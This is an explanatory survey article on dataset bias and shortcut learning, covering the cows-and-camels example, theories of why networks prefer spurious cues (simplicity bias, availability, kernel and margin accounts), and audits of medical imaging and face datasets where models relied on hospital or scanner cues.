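# Dataset Bias and Shortcut Learning: Why Models Learn Spurious Cues, Why Large Datasets Hide Them, and Which Shifts Robustness Should Cover

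## What is dataset bias, and when does it become a shortcut?

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the data a machine-learning model learns from and the situations in which people use it. It can lead to shortcut learning, in which the model learns a rule that gives right answers on data resembling its training data and wrong answers elsewhere. Both ideas belong to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labeled with the correct answer. Most of the evidence comes from image recognition, medical imaging and text.

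### Learning from examples

In supervised training each example is a pair, an input x (a photograph, say) and a label y ("cow"). The model is a function f with a great many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until f(x) comes close to y. A loss function ℓ scores each prediction, high for a bad one and low for a good one. Developers would like to minimise the risk, which is the expected loss over everything the model will meet:

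R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where the pair (X, Y) follows P(X, Y)

P(X, Y) is the joint distribution. It gives how often each combination of input and label occurs. Nobody has access to all of it, so, as the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains, training minimises the average loss over the n examples at hand and relies on that average to approximate the risk:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

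This procedure is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, and it is what "ordinary training" means in this field.

The approximation depends on the assumption that the training examples and the later cases are drawn independently from the same joint distribution (i.i.d., or "independent and identically distributed"). Developers normally test a model by shuffling their data, setting part of it aside and measuring accuracy on that part. Shuffling makes the assumption hold in the test, whether or not it holds for the cases the model meets later. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) notes that "shuffling the data is something that we do, not something that Nature does", and gives the example of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The original images came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed the writers so that the training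 and test sets would resemble each other. This mixing discarded the information about what varies from writer to writer.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

The standard illustration is a thought experiment from the same work. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by calling green landscapes cows and beige landscapes camels. Some invented numbers make the joint distribution visible. Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 photographs:

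| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 450 | 50 |
| Camel | 50 | 450 |

A rule that uses only the background is right 90% of the time. If the proportions reverse where people use the model, the rule's accuracy falls to 10%, while a rule based on the animal's shape is equally accurate in both settings.

*Dataset bias* is a systematic difference between the joint distribution of inputs and labels in the dataset and the one that the designers want the model to handle. The *intended feature* is the property of the input that the model is meant to use, here the animal's shape. A *spurious correlation*, such as the link between grass and "cow", is an association between a cue and the label that holds in the data but that nobody expects to hold in use. A *shortcut* is a learned decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when a spurious correlation changes. Because a shortcut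 is a property of the model rather than the data, a model trained on the biased photographs could in principle still go by shape, though ordinary training often favours the background.

Bias in this sense depends on how the model is used. If the model only sorts more photographs from the same collection, the table contains no bias. Torralba and Efros (2011) remark in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* that a bias-free picture of the visual world makes little sense unless the observer and the task are specified, since a wandering bird and a wandering human see quite different things.

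*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) documents this failure. A commercial image-tagging service labeled a photograph of a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but for a cow on a beach, "cow" was not among its top five tags. Beyond this anecdote, the paper reports a systematic test using images from automatic wildlife cameras at 20 places in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on images from some of the cameras misidentified the animal in 19% of new images from those cameras and in 41% of images from cameras not used in training, although the mix of species was similar. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal lowered the errors to 8% and 20%. The gap remained and was proportionally a little wider, so scenery outside the box cannot be the whole explanation.

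### Four levels of decision rule

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) place shortcuts within a nested set of decision rules. Their toy task is to tell pictures of stars from those of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller.

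| Level | Example of a rule | Training pictures | New pictures from the same distribution | Pictures from a different distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | Any white pixel means "star" | fails | fails | fails |
| Overfitting solution | Memorise each training picture | works | fails | fails |
| Shortcut | Go by location, or count white pixels | works | works | fails |
| Intended solution | Go by shape | works | works | works |

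The last two columns correspond to *in-distribution* data, which comes from the same joint distribution as the training set, and *out-of-distribution* data, which comes from a different one. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on the task, and it learned to classify by location. Its accuracy fell to random guessing when location no longer predicted the category. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in the image, could not have used this shortcut. Whether a cue becomes a shortcut therefore depends on the kind of model as well as the data.

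The bottom two rows differ in what the designers intended, which the training pictures do not show. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) includes a harsher version of the problem, a training set made up solely of red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts. Colour and shape predict the label equally well in this set, and adding more pictures of the same kind would never show which of the two the designers intended.

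### Which kind of shift exposes a shortcut

A *distribution shift* is any change in the joint distribution P(X, Y) between training and use. This distribution can be factored as P(X) · P(Y | X) or as P(Y) · P(X | Y), and textbooks classify shifts by which factor changes.

- In *covariate shift* the inputs change and the labelling does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the case of a vision model that learned from daytime images and runs at night.
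- In *label shift* the frequencies of the labels change while each class keeps its appearance, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same.
- In *concept shift* the relation between input and label changes. Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink.

A change in how often the cue accompanies each label exposes a shortcut, and none of these categories quite isolates that change. If camels become rarer and nothing else changes, that is label shift, and the background rule in the cow table still scores 90%. Its accuracy collapses when the cows are photographed on sand instead. Yet a photograph of a cow on a beach is still a photograph of a cow, so P(Y | X), taken over the whole input, has not changed, and this formally counts as covariate shift. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang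 and colleagues, 2023) studies this situation. In its synthetic data, one feature always equals the label in both training and test data, and a second, much larger in scale, agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. A linear model classified every training example correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that carries, during training only, information about the target that the core feature lacks. This definition excludes the second feature in the experiment by Puli and colleagues, because the first already determines the label, yet the model still depended on the second. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), researchers still have no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.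 The behavioural definition above (works on similar data, fails when the correlation changes) is less elegant but covers both features that add information about the label and features that don't.

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes scarcity from correlation. A dataset has class imbalance if it contains few camels, attribute imbalance if it contains few night-time pictures of either animal, and a spurious correlation if an attribute appears more often with one label than with the other. Real datasets tend to combine these problems. Waterbirds, a standard test in which a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds against backgrounds of water or land, has all three. Of its 4,795 training images, 3,498 show the most common combination of bird and background, and 56 show the rarest.

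### Clever Hans, confounders and other names

Researchers have approached this problem from several directions and given it several names. The taxonomy *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, December 2024) connects these names by defining them in relation to the task. Some input features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A correlation between any other input feature and the label is spurious, however strong it is, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation.

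They use "Clever Hans behaviour" to mean the same thing as using a shortcut. Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early twentieth century, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reacting to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. It answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when it could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when it could not. Blocking the horse's view worked as an out-of-distribution test because it removed the cue without changing the arithmetic.

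In causal inference, a "confounder" is a common cause of two things, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. For example, a bird's build influences where it lives and determines whether it counts as a waterbird, so build, the intended feature, is the confounder behind the correlation between background and label. Many machine-learning papers instead use the word for the background, which is the shortcut cue. Steinmann and colleagues sensibly recommend keeping the causal meaning.

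They also divide spurious correlations by origin. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so the correlation between the birds and water backgrounds is *world-induced* and would remain even with perfect sampling. If only the waterbird pictures happened to carry a photographer's signature, that correlation would be *sampling-induced*, because it would come from how someone assembled the dataset.

### How bias enters a dataset

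Selection is the most obvious source of dataset bias. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from patients but few from healthy men of the same age, so it collected blood from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet.

Annotators also introduce bias, because categories are often vague and people apply them differently. Torralba and Efros mention that one labeller's "grass" is another's "lawn". The source of the data can introduce bias too. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise individual hospitals, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could then use each hospital's pneumonia rate. Processing is a fourth cause. *Mind the GAP* (2024) notes that text fonts on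 chest X-rays can correlate with the diagnosis. In another case from the textbook chapter, a roadside detector for self-driving cars failed on real roads because its training images came from a game engine that drew every roadside with the same texture.

### Statistical bias and social bias

In everyday speech, "bias" usually means unfairness to people. The statistical sense also covers patterns that are unfair to nobody, such as cows appearing mostly on grass in photos, but it excludes injustices that a dataset records accurately. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses the term *historical bias* for a conflict between the world and the values people want a model to carry, which can arise even when sampling is perfect. In 2018, women made up 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives. An image search that reproduced this figure would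 be statistically accurate, but whether it should is a question about values.

Different kinds of dataset bias need different remedies. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague whose model rates female job candidates too low also collects more examples of women, but his model doesn't improve because its labels are human ratings of the candidates, and the new ratings reflect the same prejudice as the old ones.

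The two kinds of bias overlap when a model uses a social pattern as a predictive cue. Steinmann and colleagues observe that a historical bias is technically similar to any other world-induced correlation that designers do not want a model to use, so methods against shortcuts can also be used against unfairness. Geirhos and colleagues cite a hiring tool that preferred men after Amazon built it from past human decisions about résumés. Removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from other entries, such as the name of a women's college.

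## Why do models learn the shortcut and not the intended feature?

A model can learn a shortcut for either of two reasons. The shortcut may be the best predictor of the label in the training data, in which case even a perfect learner would use it. Or the intended feature may predict the label at least as well, but training still produces a model that depends on the easier cue. A better optimiser can help only in the second case, while the first calls for different data or extra information about which cue to distrust.

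### When the shortcut is the better predictor

Take the cows and camels again, with equal numbers of each. Suppose the background agrees with the label in 95% of the training photographs, while a shape cue agrees in only 90%, because some animals are far away or half hidden. Suppose also that the two cues are independent given the label, so that a cow on sand is no harder to recognise by shape than a cow on grass. Out of 1,000 photographs:

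| | Shape points to the right animal | Shape points to the wrong animal |
|---|---|---|
| Background points to the right animal | 855 | 95 |
| Background points to the wrong animal | 45 | 5 |

Bayes' rule gives the best way to combine the cues. A cue that agrees with the label in a fraction q of cases carries evidence worth ln(q / (1 − q)), its log-odds. With balanced labels and independent cues, these amounts simply add:

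ln [P(cow | cues) / P(camel | cues)] = ± ln(0.95/0.05) ± ln(0.90/0.10) = ± ln 19 ± ln 9 ≈ ± 2.94 ± 2.20

Each sign is plus if the cue points to "cow" and minus if it points to "camel". The larger term determines the sign of the sum, so the best classifier follows the background whenever the cues disagree. For a cow-shaped animal on sand, the sum is −0.75, so the odds are 19 to 9 in favour of "camel", a probability of 68%.

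This classifier has an error of 5% on the training distribution, half that of a rule based on shape. Its error anywhere else is the share of photographs with a misleading background:

| Background agrees with the label in | Error of the trained classifier | Error of the shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of photographs (training) | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% |

No other rule has a lower average error on the training distribution, so the learning did not fail here. A million more photographs from the same source would only confirm the figures of 19 and 9. A shortcut can also combine several weaker cues. Two cues that each agree with the label 80% of the time, again independently, together contribute 2 × ln 4 ≈ 2.77 and can also outweigh the shape.

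In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) found a related trade-off in linear regression. In their model, the label depends only on the intended feature (a boat, say) plus noise, but the background correlates with the boat. They measure reliance on the background by swapping in an unrelated foreground, such as a truck, and checking whether the output still follows the original label. Plain least squares does not rely on the background on average. Developers usually add regularisation, a penalty on large weights, because it lowers the error on new data from the same distribution. With enough data, the penalty that minimises this error lies in a range where reliance on the background is positive and increases with the penalty. A blue background helps predict boats as long as the boats in the test set tend to have one.

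### Simplicity bias

The log-odds argument fails when the intended feature determines the label, because a cue that is always right has infinite log-odds and should outweigh every other cue. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, point out that this happens in tasks where an object's shape determines its label. Models still rely on backgrounds in these tasks, so there must be another cause.

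One possible explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to find simple functions. SGD adjusts the weights in many small steps, each computed from a small batch of examples. Researchers had often credited this bias for large networks' ability to generalise. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied its drawbacks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature. A feature that separates the classes with one straight cut is simpler than one on which the classes alternate in five bands, which takes four cuts.

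Shah and colleagues trained networks on a synthetic dataset in which each example had 50 coordinates, any one of which was enough for perfect accuracy. One coordinate separated the classes with a single cut, and each of the others needed four. To find out which coordinates the networks used, the researchers shuffled coordinates between examples. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 others changed almost nothing. They then made the simple coordinate uninformative for 10% of the examples, which limited it to 95% accuracy, while the others still allowed 100%. The networks continued to rely on the simple coordinate, so they were less accurate than they could have been, even on data from the training distribution.

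The same group built images with a handwritten digit above a photograph, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks, and the networks relied on the digit. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports that training longer did not raise out-of-distribution accuracy on these images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) formally defined simplicity bias in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* and showed that networks with one hidden layer have it under that definition.

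The digit images are weaker evidence than they look because, as with the red squares and blue hearts described earlier, the training data do not show which cue is intended. The experiment with the degraded coordinate is stronger evidence because its training data favoured the complex features.

### Predictivity and availability

Counting straight pieces leaves out other things that make a cue easy to use, such as its size in the image. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore separates a cue's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

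Hermann and colleagues vary how predictive a feature is and how available it is independently. They generate each synthetic example from two hidden numbers, one for the intended feature and one for the potential shortcut. The sign of the first matches the label 90% of the time, and they choose how often the sign of the second does. They then embed both numbers in a 100-dimensional input. Multiplying a number by a larger factor before embedding it makes it more available, and passing it through layers of a random network makes it less available. Because the two numbers correlate, even the statistically optimal classifier would make some use of both. Hermann and colleagues therefore define *shortcut bias* as the model's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's reliance on it.

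When two cues were equally predictive, the trained networks relied more on the more available one. When its advantage in availability was large enough, they relied on it even if it was the poorer predictor. This bias grew with the number of layers and also depended on the activation function, the operation each unit applies to its input. Networks with purely linear units showed relatively little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. The usual nonlinear unit is the ReLU, which passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero.

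The same pattern appeared in images. When the colour of a circle and the colour of a square both indicated the label, a standard image network (ResNet-18) relied on whichever shape covered more pixels. It relied on a circle four times as large as the square even when the circle was less predictive. Hermann and colleagues also trained the network on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time and the background's predictiveness varied. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in the "wrong" setting fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background, removing patches of it or removing its colour raised accuracy on those birds. Backgrounds may be such common shortcuts partly because they fill most of the picture.

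### The kernel account

To explain why available cues win, several researchers use the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), a function that measures how much a training step on one input changes the model's output on another. Suppose a small adjustment of the weights raises the "cow" score of one pasture photograph. If the same adjustment raises the score of other pasture photographs as well, the kernel has a large value for those pairs. Formally,

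K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists how strongly the output for x responds to each weight.

In extremely wide networks the kernel hardly changes during training, which makes the course of training easy to calculate. The kernel splits the network's outputs into separate patterns, its *eigenfunctions*. One pattern might be high for grass and low for sand, another high for cow shapes and low for camel shapes. Each pattern has an eigenvalue λ, and if the loss is the squared error, the error along that pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t the training time. If the background pattern had an eigenvalue of 10 and the shape pattern an eigenvalue of 1, 74% of the shape error would remain when the background error had fallen to 5% of its initial value.

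Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that shortcuts are the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. They analyse a linear network on data that form clusters, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. In the simplest case, where the cluster centres lie in perpendicular directions, the eigenvalue for a cluster and its weight in the fully trained model are

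eigenvalue = V + πm²  weight = πm / (V + πm²)

Here π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from the origin, and V is the average variance within clusters. The model therefore learns large clusters first, and they also keep more influence on the final model when the clusters are spread out. With m = 1 and V = 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and a cluster with 5% gets 0.09. If the clusters are very tight, with V = 0.001, the weights are 1.00 and 0.98, and the imbalance has almost no effect on the final model.

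This qualifies the idea that linear networks are safe. In Hermann and colleagues' kernel analysis, a linear network is equally sensitive to both cues whatever their availability, but the analysis assumes that the variance within each class is small, which Lim and colleagues criticise as unrealistic. Hermann and colleagues also varied the scale of a cue, whereas Lim and colleagues varied the share of the data. The model of Puli and colleagues described earlier, which relied wrongly on a large-scale cue, was also linear.

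The support from real images is weaker. Lim and colleagues measured how well various labellings align with the leading eigenfunctions of a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The "shortcut labels" aligned better than the true ones. However, they had found these labels by inspecting the network's test-set predictions, so it is not very surprising that they were easy for the network to learn. A cleaner test used digits with a patch in the corner, and enlarging the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels increased its measured availability.

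### Two ways to fail at an easy task

Nagarajan and colleagues asked why a linear classifier would use the background even in "easy" tasks, from which they had removed every complication they could. In these tasks, the intended feature (the animal) determines the label perfectly, and its distribution never changes. The background takes only two values in training and is independent of the animal's exact appearance given the label. The two features occupy separate parts of the input.

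At first sight it should not. Code cow and camel shapes as +1 and −1, and grass and sand as +1 and −1. Training on the usual classification losses gradually approaches the *maximum-margin* classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. With weight w₁ on shape and w₂ on background, the requirements are:

- w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 for cows on grass and camels on sand
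- w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1 for cows on sand and camels on grass

The smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the model ignores the background even if only one photograph in a thousand breaks the pattern.

Real images differ from these four points in a way that brings the background back. Cows don't all look alike, and Nagarajan and colleagues observed that separating more images by their intended features takes larger weights. They suspect that bigger samples contain more of the hard cases. Separating the whole training set by shape is therefore expensive. It is cheaper to let the background handle the majority and to use shape only for the few exceptions. They call this imbalance a *geometric skew*. If r is the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for the whole set, the weight on the background satisfies

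1 − 2√r ≤ w₂ ≤ 1/r − 1

As the exceptions become rarer, r approaches 0 and w₂ must approach 1. Reversing the background changes an example's score by 2w₂, so an example that only just met the required score of 1 is misclassified once w₂ exceeds one half. If r = 1, the upper bound is 0 and the background has no influence.

Their second mechanism, the *statistical skew*, comes from the dynamics of gradient descent and affects even the four-point task. At the start of training, all examples have about the same loss, so the first steps follow each feature's average correlation with the label. If the background agrees with the label 95% of the time, its weight initially grows by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 for every 1.00 that the weight on shape grows. Later steps undo this only slowly, because by then the model classifies nearly everything correctly, so the loss is small and the steps are tiny. After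 t steps, the background's contribution relative to shape declines only as 1/ln t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

To isolate this second effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of an image set, one with a spurious cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Duplicates add no new points to separate, so the geometry stayed the same. The networks trained on the unbalanced set were still less robust to changes in the cue, on both digits and small photographs.

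Researchers disagree about how much the maximum margin is to blame for shortcut learning. Puli and colleagues hold it responsible and designed loss functions that favour equal margins for all examples. In their linear task, equal margins guarantee that the model depends only on the perfect feature. Lim and colleagues reply that a very strong version of such a penalty gives the same decision boundary as squared-error training, which also favours large clusters. Equal margins remove one cause of shortcut learning but not the others. The two results are compatible because the guarantee covers a task with a perfect feature, while Lim and colleagues' result concerns clusters with appreciable spread.

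### Does a larger model help?

A model is *overparameterised* when it is larger than it needs to be to fit every training example. Such models usually have a lower average error than smaller ones, but *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that they can have a higher *worst-group error*. This is the error on the combination of label and shortcut cue where the model does worst, such as waterbirds on land. The models were trained with extra weight on the rare groups so that each group counted equally.

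| | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, models that fit every training example |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (blonde hair, correlated with gender) | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

One explanation is that large models can memorise, and that training favours solutions that memorise as little as possible. Because the exceptions are heavily weighted, a small model has to learn a rule that works for them too. A large model can classify most examples by their background and memorise the exceptions. Once it fits every example, the extra weights don't change the solution that training reaches.

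A rough count for one of the simulations illustrates the argument. Of its 3,000 examples, 10% broke the spurious correlation, so a model that used the spurious cue had to memorise about 300. The intended feature was noisy, and even a model that used it ideally would get about 16% of examples wrong and have to memorise about 480, so the shortcut needed less memorising. If half the examples broke the correlation, the shortcut would require memorising 1,500. In the experiments with balanced groups, larger models did have lower worst-group error than smaller ones. Discarding most of the majority-group examples had a similar effect on CelebA, where a large model trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data reached a worst-group error of 15.1%.

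Later work narrowed this finding considerably. Sagawa and colleagues had already noted that without the extra weights, worst-group error was high at every model size. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021), Pham, Chan and colleagues tested ordinary training on images and text with several families of networks, and found that larger models never did worse on the rare groups. Among models pretrained on another dataset, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Models trained from scratch gained nothing from size. The loss function also matters. *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (2022) analyses a linear setting in which a suitably adjusted loss makes the bound on worst-group error shrink exponentially as the model grows, even when group sizes are very unequal.

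Making a model very wide can also have the effect of penalizing its weights. Bombari and Mondelli proved that a very wide model with random, fixed hidden units behaves like linear regression with a weight penalty, even if the developer sets the penalty to zero. The strength of this built-in penalty depends on the activation function. The model picked up the spurious correlation with tanh, a common activation function, but almost none of it with a nearly linear one.

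### Are shortcuts inevitable?

Hermann and colleagues describe shortcut bias as an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures. Their theorem covers a network with one very wide hidden layer of ReLU units, tightly clustered data and an approximation of the kernel. In that setting, the network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product aμ, where a is the cue's scale and μ is a measure of predictivity (1.28 for a cue that is right 90% of the time, 1.04 for 85%, 0.52 for 70%). If the intended feature is right 90% of the time, the network is more sensitive to a shortcut that is right 85% of the time once the shortcut's scale is about 1.24 times as large. A shortcut that is right 70% of the time needs a scale about 2.4 times as large. Below those factors, the network is more sensitive to the intended feature. On this account, a cue's availability, represented here by its scale,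 inevitably has some effect on sensitivity. The theorem gives little idea of how large that effect is, since the difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* offers even weaker support for its newer claim that existing models "almost inevitably face the risk of shortcut learning". Its theorem states that if a core feature exists, any model with an accuracy strictly between 0 and 100% has some shortcut feature related to it. This definition of a shortcut feature is so broad that almost every imperfect model has one, whatever caused its errors.

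The other results come with conditions as well, and in each case there are circumstances in which the intended feature prevails:

| Result | What it assumes | When the intended feature prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds calculation | Two imperfect, independent cues and the best possible classifier | It agrees with the label more often than the shortcut does |
| Bombari and Mondelli | Linear regression, label determined by the intended feature plus noise | No penalty on the weights (on average) |
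| Lim and colleagues | Linear network, squared error, clustered data | Clusters of equal size, or with very little spread |
| Nagarajan and colleagues | Linear classifier, perfect intended feature, two-valued background | Neither skew is present |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Noisy intended feature, model large enough to memorise | Exceptions are common, or the spurious cue is itself noisy |

Which feature a model relies on also depends on how long it has trained, since it can learn the shortcut first and the intended feature later. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the shortcut comes first early in training if its strength multiplied by its correlation with the label exceeds the strength of the intended feature. If the shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of examples, the correlation is 0.90, so the shortcut has to be only about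 1.1 times as strong as the intended feature.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a task where the label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, which no linear rule can capture. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a fraction λ of examples. They proved that a network with one hidden layer learns the shortcut exponentially fast. Most examples then have low loss, which leaves little training signal for learning the real rule. If λ shrinks towards zero quickly enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut matches the label and to 0% on the rest, even with enough data to learn the rule if the shortcut were absent.

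The outcome can be different when λ, the share of examples that are exceptions, is fixed. In simulations with 100 inputs, several units began to learn the intended feature after about 500 steps. For a simplified version with a single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculated that the intended feature, while still weak, grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). The rate is 0.28 when 5% of examples are exceptions, 0.09 when 1% are, and 0.014 when 0.1% are. The model learns the intended feature from the exceptions, so learning takes much longer as they become rarer.

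In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) also found that, with unlimited fresh examples, the network learned the intended feature later when the spurious feature was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. The delay grew abruptly once the correlation passed a certain level. Yet even when the spurious feature agreed with the label 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the intended feature perfectly. Real training sets are finite, and on limited data, slower early learning was associated with poorer final performance.

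However, Qiu and colleagues found that the shortcut and the intended feature occupied separate groups of units, and that the shortcut's units remained after the network had mastered the intended feature. Retraining only the final layer on balanced data reduced the model's reliance on the shortcut, mainly by lowering the weights on those units.

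## What have audits of biased datasets found?

Shortcuts also appear in datasets built for practical use. An audit usually begins when researchers suspect one cue. They then hide the cue, hide everything else, or test the model on data in which the cue no longer correlates with the label. The cues described below came from equipment, medical treatment, the people who wrote the examples, or the way the dataset was assembled.

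Many of the medical studies score their models by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

### Hospitals and scanners

The pneumonia detector mentioned earlier comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018). They pooled 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. A network could identify an image's source more than 99.9% of the time.

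About 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of the others did. A simple rule, without using the lungs, could rank Mount Sinai images as more likely to show pneumonia. If we draw one image at random from each group, this rule ranks them correctly in about 0.92 × 0.80 ≈ 0.74 of pairs. In another 0.25, both images come from the same hospital and tie. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

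Their detector, trained on the pooled images, scored 0.931 on held-out images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana University. Differences between the hospitals other than their pneumonia rates may explain some of that drop. The Indiana figure is also imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because few patients there had pneumonia.

During the pandemic, many groups built COVID-19 detectors by taking X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of everyone else from another. Any difference between the collections then predicts the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) tested such models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. AUROC was about 0.99 on held-out images from the training sources but between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from other hospital systems. Heat maps of the image regions that most affected the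 output highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that radiographers place on a film to mark left and right. Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024), in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*, describe an earlier study in which Majeed and colleagues drew such maps for 12 standard networks and a custom one. The networks concentrated on the lungs in only a few cases. Some of the highlighted areas lay outside the body, and some overlapped with text printed on the image.

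Scanners of the same model can leave different traces in their images. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, examined four photoacoustic scanners of one type. These scanners send laser pulses into tissue and record the ultrasound it emits as it absorbs the light, which can show, for example, how much oxygen the blood carries. The four differed in laser energy at each wavelength, sensor noise and which sensors had failed. The researchers corrected patients' images from two of the scanners for faulty sensors, noise and differences in depth, which largely removed the visible artefacts. A network could still identify the scanner with an AUROC of 1.0. Given only a patch of 3 × 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, it scored 0.98 with all wavelengths and 0.74 with a single one.

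A diagnostic model won't necessarily rely on the scanner just because a network can identify it. To find out when one does, Bender and colleagues trained models to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs, and varied the correlation between scanner and diagnosis in the training data. They measured this correlation with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when two yes-or-no variables are unrelated and ±1 when one determines the other. If there are equal numbers of patients and healthy people, and of scans from each machine, a coefficient of ±0.5 means that three quarters of the patients were scanned on one machine and three quarters of the healthy people on the other.

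A model trained on data in which scanner and diagnosis were partly correlated did well when the test data had the same correlation or a stronger one, but its AUROC declined steadily as the correlation weakened and then reversed. It tended to classify people as sick if they had been scanned on the machine associated with illness in training, and as healthy if they had been scanned on the other. When scanner and diagnosis were perfectly correlated in training, the models relied on the scanner alone. A model trained on uncorrelated data performed about equally well on every test set, although its images contained the same scanner-specific features. This is stronger evidence of shortcut learning than a drop in accuracy at a new hospital, because the researchers changed only the joint distribution of scanner and diagnosis. It also suggests that studies using several machines can address the problem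 by scanning patients and healthy volunteers in equal proportions on each.

Yale Faces B, a set of laboratory portraits for testing face recognition, has a similar problem. Erukude and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dhar and Shamir cut a 20 × 20 pixel patch containing only background from the top left corner of every portrait and trained a network on the patches. The network identified the right person about 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.57% for guessing. On Kvasir, a collection of images from endoscopic examinations, accuracy with corner patches was about 30.75%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The patches look blank to a person, so inspecting them would not have revealed the cue.

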